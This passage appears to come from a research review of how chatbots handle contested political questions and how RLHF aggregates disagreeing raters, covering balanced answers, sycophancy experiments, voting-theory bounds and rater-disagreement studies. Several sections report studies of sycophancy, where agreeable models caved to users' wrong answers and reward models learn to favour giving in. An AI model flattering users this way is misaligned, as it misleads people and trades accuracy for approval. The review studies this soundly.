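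The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. On the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models had originally argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that US states remain divided. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people found neutral answers less biased and of higher quality. People were also more likely to trust these answers and to consider using the model that wrote them.

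Hall reports in Free Systems that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted, ahead of answers slanted towards their own party. This seems to contradict PARETO, where people gave the highest approval to answers on their own side. People may not notice a slant they agree with, in which case some of the answers they judged unslanted would have been answers they agreed with. That would fit the fairness ratings in PARETO. The results may also differ because Hall grouped people by party, while PARETO grouped them by their position on each issue. Most PARETO participants took a liberal position on some issues and a conservative one on others, so an answer that favours someone's party may still oppose their view.

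The results of the experiment with neutral instructions are closer to PARETO's. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, and PARETO's balanced answer improved on GPT-5.4's default only on the conservative side. Both projects suggest that a more balanced answer can do at least as well as a model's usual answer, even if many readers would prefer one that takes their own side.

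Both studies also used only US participants. PARETO's participants came from Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and were mostly women. Stray and colleagues set recruitment targets of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. A two-sided format suits issues that divide Americans into two camps, but readers in a country with five large parties might find it inadequate.

### Presenting the other side and contradicting the user

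A chatbot can present an opposing view alongside the user's own, or it can argue against the user. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches. In the study, 83 students each talked with one of three chatbots about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbots were based on GPT-3.5, an old model.

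| Chatbot | Average trust (1 to 7) | Students who changed their stance |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one argument for the student's view and one against | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed with the student | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed with the student | 4.56 | 59% |

The students trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the one that agreed with them. They had much less trust in the one that contradicted them, though it changed the most minds. Each group had fewer than 30 students, and the only statistically significant difference in stance changes was between the balanced and disagreeing chatbots. Still, the trust ratings suggest that people object more to being contradicted than to reading the other side's case.

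In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy proposals, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. People rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version.

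Naveed and Fain also tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%. Higher approval went with lower accuracy here, which is good evidence against using approval as the only measure of quality. It is weaker evidence against balanced answers, because the accuracy-first version challenged users and was not instructed to set out several views.

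### Which chatbot do people choose?

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's view, one stayed impartial and offered several perspectives, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming chatbot.

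People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful, so better advice was not the main reason for their choice. The impartial chatbot may also have been at a disadvantage because it seemed cold, as Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove any validating language from its replies. The result may not apply to politics, because people may want comfort when they talk about a friendship and information when they ask about a carbon tax.

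However, people do not seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more agreeable. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People found the more agreeable chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

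This is compatible with the choice Ibrahim and colleagues observed, because the two studies tested different ranges of agreeableness. In one, people preferred an affirming chatbot to one with all affirmation removed. In the other, they preferred an ordinary chatbot to an extremely agreeable one. Naveed and Fain likewise found that neither of their two agreeable versions was rated higher than ordinary GPT-5.4-mini. Current assistants may already agree with users about as much as users want, so agreeing more would do little to raise ratings, while agreeing less would lower them somewhat.

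Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) address that penalty in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They argue that when users show displeasure, a reward model trained on their preferences learns to favour replies that give in. An assistant that agrees with everyone can look pluralistic because its replies, taken together, contain every view, even though each user hears only their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want disagreement to be visible within a single conversation, which is close to what an unrequested Overton answer provides.

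### Trust and learning

Decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggest that people learn from opposing views, which makes their ratings of answers that include those views matter more. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than participants who had no conversation. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Participants randomly assigned the more agreeable chatbot converged less, so the slant of the conversation affected their decisions. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

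The benefit depends partly on whether people think the model is fair. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If a record of balanced answers on contested questions makes people less likely to suspect bias, it could help a model correct them on factual ones. Nobody has tested that link directly, although approval in PARETO correlated strongly with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again.

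Trust can also make people less careful. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), an interview study of a chatbot that helps voters compare political parties, most users considered the chatbot's comparisons balanced and trusted it to some degree, and few questioned its claims. One user with a negative attitude to AI accepted its recommendations at face value until reminded that they might be inaccurate.

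## Does pooling votes select the answer that serves people best?

Pooling votes does not always select the answer that serves people best. A comparison records which of two answers a rater prefers but loses much of the strength of that preference, so a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining people's preferences into a joint decision, gives exact limits on how much this can reduce average satisfaction. The worst cases for RLHF are severe, but they depend on which answers the raters compared. Even a method with high average satisfaction may serve a minority badly or give each reader only one viewpoint.

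### A vote among three answers

Suppose 60% of users take one side of an issue and 40% take the other. A model can argue for either side or give a balanced answer. The approval scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are close to the averages in PARETO. The two blocs are invented, and everyone in a bloc gives each answer the same score.

| Answer | Approval in the 60% bloc | Approval in the 40% bloc | Average approval |
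|---|---|---|---|
| For the majority's side | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| For the minority's side | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Replacing the balanced answer with the majority's raises approval by 0.06 for each member of the majority and lowers it by 0.21 for each member of the minority. If the majority's share is p, average approval changes by 0.06p − 0.21(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 0.21/0.27, or about 78%.

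If users always vote for the answer they approve of more, the majority's answer beats both the balanced answer and the minority's answer by 60 to 40. The result would be the same whether the minority's approval fell by 0.01 or by 0.60. For any majority between 50% and 78%, strict voting therefore selects an answer that lowers average approval.

Real raters are less consistent, especially when two answers seem about equally good. A common way to model this is to apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each rater separately:

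$$P(\text{rater picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2)=\sigma\big(k\,[u(y_1)-u(y_2)]\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here u is the rater's approval of an answer, and k sets how closely choices follow approval. With k = 10, a member of the majority picks their own side's answer over the balanced one only 65% of the time, because their approval of the two differs only slightly. A member of the minority picks the balanced answer over the majority's 89% of the time. The balanced answer wins with 57% of all votes, so the consistency of people's choices still gives some information about how strongly they prefer an answer.

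As k rises, the majority's votes also become more consistent, and its size affects the result more. The winner changes near k = 27, where a rater would choose correctly 99.9% of the time between answers that differed by 0.25, one step on PARETO's five-point scale. Raters are probably less reliable than that, which favours the balanced answer in this example.

### Reward fitting as a Borda count

A reward model has to rank many answers at once, so a single head-to-head vote does not settle its scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win, on average, against the other answers in the pool:

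$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score. Fitting adjusts each reward until the slope of the training loss is zero. At that point, an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

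Borda scores favour answers that do reasonably well against all the others. In the three-answer example, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the majority's answer gets the highest reward only when k is above about 32. When k is between 27 and 32, the majority's answer beats the balanced answer head to head but gets a lower reward, because the balanced answer does better against the minority's answer. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

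An answer's reward also depends on which other answers it is compared against. With k = 30, the balanced answer gets the highest reward if the minority's answer makes up a third of the comparison pool. If the minority answer's share falls below about 22%, the majority's answer overtakes the balanced one, although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the composition of the pool can be fairly arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but it requires a measure of how similar two answers are.

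Some developers discard even more information by taking a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. A 51–49 split then has the same effect as a 99–1 split. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. If 80% of its users come from high-income families, most will prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

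Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards can misrank two answers by average satisfaction even when a majority prefers the more satisfying answer in every pair. They also show that no algorithm can always recover the correct ranking from comparisons that lack information about the rater, no matter how many comparisons it has. The fitted rewards do rank answers by average satisfaction when individual tastes vary in the same way around every answer's average. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving extra weight to strong preferences is not always desirable.

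One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into two camps with strong preferences, because both produce a 50–50 vote. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to work out which types of people make up the population. A developer could then optimise for average satisfaction or some other goal. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

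Practical reward models are also limited because they score answers through shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model must score answers that no rater has seen. Results from voting theory are therefore a better guide to how RLHF combines votes than to how it generalises from them.

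### Nash learning

Instead of giving each answer a score, a developer can train a model to win comparisons directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first fit a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy (the rule that gives each answer its probability) with the best result against its toughest opponent:

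$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. During training, the current model and an opponent each generate an answer, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the reward. The opponent is either a blend of the current and initial models or an average of past versions.

The two approaches differ most when majorities form a cycle. Munos and colleagues imagine three answers and three equally large groups. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs, so its votes on them split evenly. Overall, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with two thirds of the vote. Every answer loses to another, so a policy that always gives the same answer can be beaten. The Nash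 solution therefore gives each answer a third of the time.

Suppose the first group shrinks from 33.3% to 32.3% and the other two groups split the difference equally. The Nash solution barely changes: it gives answers 1 and 2 33.8% each and answer 3 32.3%. But answer 1 now has the highest reward, so a model that maximises reward always gives that answer.

The contrast is smaller once RLHF includes its usual KL penalty. Answer 1's fitted reward is only about 0.01 and 0.02 points higher than those of the other two answers. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, the trained model would give answer 1 about 37% of the time at β = 0.1 and 67% at β = 0.01.

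Nash learning preserves variety only when no single answer beats all the others. In the three-answer example with strict voting, the majority's answer beats both others, so Nash learning without a penalty would give it every time, as RLHF would. The experiments by Munos and colleagues used text summaries, so they provide little evidence about contested opinions.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost?

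In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case. A method's distortion is the highest average satisfaction any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means it delivers half of what was achievable. In the three-answer example, choosing the majority's answer gives a distortion of 0.69/0.64, or about 1.07. A guarantee has to hold for every possible population, including those where distortion is much higher.

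Gölz and colleagues assume that satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and that raters choose by the noisy formula above. Their symbol for k is β, which here has nothing to do with the KL penalty. If each person supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. For RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression. When k is large, RLHF's true worst case is at least about k, or twice that of Nash learning.

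| k | Chance of picking an answer that is 0.25 better | Nash learning's distortion (the best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 78% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 92% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 27 | 99.9% | 13.5 | 182 |

Higher values of k are worse because strict voters reveal less about how strongly they feel. An example based on the proof shows where the limit comes from. With k = 10, suppose that 4.8% of people rate a special answer 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else rates the special answer 0 and all the others 0.01. The small group votes for the special answer almost every time, but the large group votes against it only 52.5% of the time because its preference is so weak. As a result, every pair of answers splits 50–50, and the votes do not show which answer is special, even though its average satisfaction is about five times that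 of any other (0.048 against 0.0095).

Nash learning reaches the limit because its policy does at least as well as any other policy in direct comparisons, including the one with the highest average satisfaction. A policy that gave people far less satisfaction could not match that one. RLHF instead scores each answer by its record against the whole pool. Votes can misrepresent satisfaction twice, once when the winning answer is compared with the pool and again when the best answer is, so the proof for RLHF squares the factor.

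A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result. In the three-answer example with k = 30, the majority's answer narrowly wins its direct comparisons, so Nash learning without a penalty selects it, and average approval is 0.64. If raters compare all pairs equally often, RLHF selects the balanced answer, and average approval is 0.69.

### The dispute over RLHF's worst case

RLHF's guarantee gets much worse when training must also keep the model close to its reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with k. Their example has three answers, A, B and C. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never gives C, so training can only shift probability between A and B.

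Most people like C best, find A slightly worthwhile and get nothing from B. A tiny minority loves B. Hardly anyone picks A or B over C, but the minority prefers B so strongly that B beats C slightly more often than A does, which gives B the higher reward. With k = 10, a minority of 3 people in 10,000 is enough to cause this. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B, and average satisfaction is about 330 times lower than with A. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee in this setting.

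Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this failure comes from the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model gives. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits how extreme rewards can be. When the compared answers come from the same distribution as the reference model's, distortion is at most proportional to k, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left that case open, so the two results are compatible.

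When the distributions differ, Oko and colleagues find a distortion of roughly kB in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. Because of the logarithm, a 22,000-fold mismatch contributes only about 10. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail merely because users' preferences differ.

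Both papers consider worst cases, so neither shows how much satisfaction users of a typical assistant lose. But they give developers a reason to have people compare answers sampled from the reference model. A public dataset of answers from other models may not meet that condition.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A high average can hide a badly served minority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore proposed maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off:

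$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_u is a reward model for group u. The method discovers the groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models and repeating. At each later step of training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the model for that group.

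In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. Those two preferences are compatible, unlike opposite political positions.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first number in each cell is for the group that was larger in the 10-to-1 data.

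| Pair of groups | One reward, 10-to-1 data | One reward, equal groups | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 45% | 56% / 52% | 58% / 60% |
| 2 | 54% / 46% | 54% / 54% | 55% / 56% |
| 3 | 56% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 58% / 56% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over ordinary RLHF on the lopsided data. But it seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so a fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the gain is 2 to 8 points. The majority did slightly worse with MaxMin-RLHF, scoring 0.3 to 1.1 points below its best result with a single reward model at any ratio of group sizes. Each evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

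The loss can be larger when preferences conflict. In the three-answer example, the max-min rule chooses the balanced answer however small the minority is. With a 95% majority, that choice lowers average approval from 0.74 to 0.69 to protect 5% of users. The rule also needs rewards that are comparable between groups. Because reward scores have no natural zero, shifting all of one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025), which presents a later method for combining preferences, describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable in training and resource-intensive, since it requires several reward models.

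A less absolute rule is to maximise average satisfaction while limiting how much any person or group can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of such rules and shows that max-min protection is a special case. With the 95% majority, a developer might require average approval of at least 0.60 in the minority. The model could then give the majority's answer in up to 43% of replies and the balanced one in the rest, which would raise overall average approval to as much as 0.71. This approach requires separate estimates of each person's or group's preferences, which Wojtowicz and colleagues assume are a weighted sum of known features of the answers.

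### Guarantees for overlapping groups

These methods look for one policy to serve everyone, but an assistant with user accounts can give different answers to different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this ability to extend the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to many groups at once. Running Nash learning separately for each group works only if nobody belongs to more than one, because a user who is young, rural and religious would need three policies at the same time. Treating every combination as its own group also scales poorly, since ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

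Their algorithm combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, then updates them using that user's single comparison. With enough data, each group's distortion is no worse than the best possible bound for a whole population. The data required grow slowly with the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as one that includes everyone. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1.

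In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The group received about 93% of the best satisfaction that any one policy could have given it, up from 78%. Brodkey and colleagues also tested six answers to one question, but a language model supplied those ratings. The method requires users' group memberships during both training and use, and it protects only groups listed in advance.

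### Satisfaction and coverage

None of these objectives rewards coverage directly. Five ways of answering give the following results in the 60–40 example, where coverage counts each side as one view.

| Way of answering | Average approval | Approval in the less satisfied bloc | Coverage of one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's side | 0.64 | 0.48 | 50% |
| Always the minority's side | 0.59 | 0.48 | 50% |
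| Always balanced | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Majority's side 60% of the time, minority's 40% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Each user's own side | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

The 60–40 mixture achieves distributional pluralism and treats the minority better than always taking the majority's side, but it lowers average approval. It corresponds to random dictatorship, a voting rule that follows the wishes of one randomly chosen person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this rule, unlike the Borda count, never gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

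Telling each user what they already think scores highest on both measures of satisfaction, but no reader sees an opposing argument. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views. A groupwise method could learn to personalise in this way if its groups followed political lines and its raters preferred their own side's case.

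The balanced answer has the highest average of the four policies that treat everyone alike, but only because readers on both sides rated it highly. If they rated it 0.60 instead of 0.69, the majority's answer would have a higher average. A max-min rule limited to a single answer would still choose the balanced one, because 0.60 is higher than the losing side's 0.48 rating of a one-sided answer. If the rule could mix answers, it would alternate evenly between the two one-sided ones, because each bloc's approval would then average 0.615.

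## Does it matter whose feedback is collected and how disagreement is handled?

Both matter, although the main experiment on the question found that some ways of handling disagreement had larger effects than who gave the ratings. Which answers raters see also matters, because they can't choose an answer they aren't shown. Whether developers should preserve disagreement depends on its cause.

### What a 37% disagreement rate can mean

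Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate for HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who made the choices about 63% of the time on average, so the 37% measures disagreement between researchers and crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. Two people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time.

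Two opposite explanations fit this number equally well. Suppose first that every pair contains one better answer, and that each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters disagree when one is right and the other is wrong:

$$P(\text{disagree})=2a(1-a)$$

If two raters each independently pick the wrong answer about 24.5% of the time, they will disagree about 37% of the time. Two people picked at random will disagree just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 75.5% of people prefer one answer and 24.5% prefer the other.

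If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, adding raters makes the majority label more accurate. The majority of three raters picks the better answer 85% of the time, and the majority of 25 picks it more than 99% of the time. But if raters disagree because their values differ, adding raters removes most of the minority's remaining influence on the labels. The minority's answer gets 15% of the labels with three raters and less than 1% with 25.

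Voting helped in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project. A single worker agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three workers agreed with them 77% of the time. The formula predicts 78% if workers and researchers are equally reliable, but also if both groups contain the same stable split of opinion. Better evidence that some disagreement was error is that the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion can also produce conformity, though that seems less likely to explain such a large difference when people can check a summary against its source.

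### How a study could tell error from conviction

Asking the same raters twice would show whether the 37% disagreement comes from random error or from settled differences in preference. Raters who err at random would repeat their earlier choice only 63% of the time, while raters with settled preferences would nearly always repeat it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend building such checks into preference datasets. Researchers can repeat items in a later session, reword a question without changing its meaning, and randomise the order of the answers. A choice that changes with the wording or order probably isn't a stable preference, but it may still be informative. For example, the person may see merit in both answers and give more weight to whichever consideration comes to mind.

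Raters can be consistent over time and still interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want researchers to check raters' interpretations as well as their consistency. HH-RLHF is vulnerable to this problem because Anthropic largely let its workers define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

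Raters can also make the same mistake every time. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and repeating the comparison would make this mistake look like a firm preference. Telling the raters that the links were dead would be a better test.

Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out in a vote. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Unreliable raters can therefore decide a majority. But some of the removed ratings may have been useful, and such a filter could also exclude people whose views are real but depend on context.

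### Taste, ambiguity and forced choices

Much disagreement between raters has causes other than mistakes or conflicting values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several raters per comparison. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the team excluded pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. The team then read samples of the remaining disputed pairs and categorized the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

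| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

These figures are evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. They also mean that a developer who keeps every disagreement in an ordinary dataset will mostly keep differences in taste, such as preferred answer length, and relatively few differences in political or moral views. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters, so these causes are informed guesses.

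Anyone who wants to repeat this analysis needs the individual ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the makers of HelpSteer2 first published only average scores and added the individual ratings later.

Some disagreement may arise only because the task forces people to choose. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Two people who accept both dates might still choose differently in a forced comparison, and their choices would count as a conflict when training a reward model.

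For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner discards answers that people consider valid. But the 79% is weak evidence of distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, with three raters each, the result would have been about 80%. The experiment does show that people often accept more than one answer, which a forced comparison cannot record.

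### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's behavior changes with the group of people whose ratings are used to train it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a small open model without safety filtering, so that raters would see a wide range of problems.

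Groups rated the same answers differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a difference in average ratings.

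The team then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. GPT-4o mini scored the results for toxicity and emotional awareness. The team also varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm. The table shows the difference each choice made, where 0.01 is about one percentage point. Each difference in the last three rows is one reported average minus another.

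| Choice | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 | No significant difference |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | No significant difference | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | No significant difference | +0.046 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | −0.084 | Not tested |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | −0.044 | Not tested |
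| DPO instead of GRPO | −0.139 | +0.055 |

The choice of rater group had a detectable effect, about as large as the effect of the rating scale but smaller than the effects of disagreement handling and the algorithm. Women saw more toxicity in the original answers, and models trained on their ratings produced less of it. Liberals and White participants rated the original answers lower on emotional awareness, and models trained on their ratings scored higher on it. Both results are consistent with the idea that stricter raters produce models that better meet their standards.

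But GPT-4o mini scored every model by the same standard. If conservatives and liberals mean different things by emotional awareness, a higher score for the liberal-trained model may only reflect a standard closer to the liberals' meaning. To find out whether each model served its own group better, researchers would have to ask members of that group. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which supports its general accuracy but doesn't show whose standard it used.

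People within a group also disagreed with one another. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic labels are best used to define and audit a population, and shouldn't be used as if each group had a single viewpoint. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women would not guarantee that the sample included the main views within either group.

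### Keeping, averaging or outvoting dissent

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling the same ratings. Their most cited result is that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. The label counts below are from before the team converted the labels into training pairs. The count for full consensus is an estimate based on how often raters agreed.

| Treatment | Labels available | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
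|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the advantage of keeping every rating could instead come from having more data, since it supplies about three times as many labels as taking a vote. The very poor result for unanimous cases may be largely due to how few there were.

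Averaging achieved 95% of the full effect, and it is the more informative comparison because it uses no more labels than voting. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, a vote records 1 and the dissenter has no influence, while the average rounds to 2. The result suggests that most of the benefit comes from letting dissent change the label, and that a model can benefit without seeing each person's rating separately. An average still gives only one label per answer, so it cannot show that the raters were split into two camps.

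Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, but the study counted a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. Three people choosing scores at random would differ 96% of the time. The 85.3% figure doesn't show how many answers divided people into opposing sides.

Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point rating scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. But all the participants had used the five-point scale. The researchers merged categories afterwards and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment therefore shows what developers lose when they discard detail from ratings, but not how people would have responded to a simpler scale.

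When the team trained for lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness together, DPO changed toxicity by −0.159 and emotional awareness by +0.084, while GRPO changed them by −0.020 and +0.029. DPO trained on toxicity alone changed toxicity by −0.243 and emotional awareness by +0.068. Adding the second goal therefore made DPO's toxicity reduction about a third smaller, with no significant further gain in emotional awareness.

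All these changes were improvements on the untuned model, so Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives made the models safer. But a model can lower its toxicity by becoming evasive, and we don't know how helpful the trained models were because the team collected helpfulness ratings but didn't use them in the evaluation. The 53% is evidence that preserving dissent can improve one kind of quality, but it is little evidence about coverage because the team didn't measure how many viewpoints the answers contained.

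### Giving raters a real choice

Better handling of votes cannot recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater can still choose the warmest or the shortest, but the dataset will not show that they wanted an answer that affirmed their faith.

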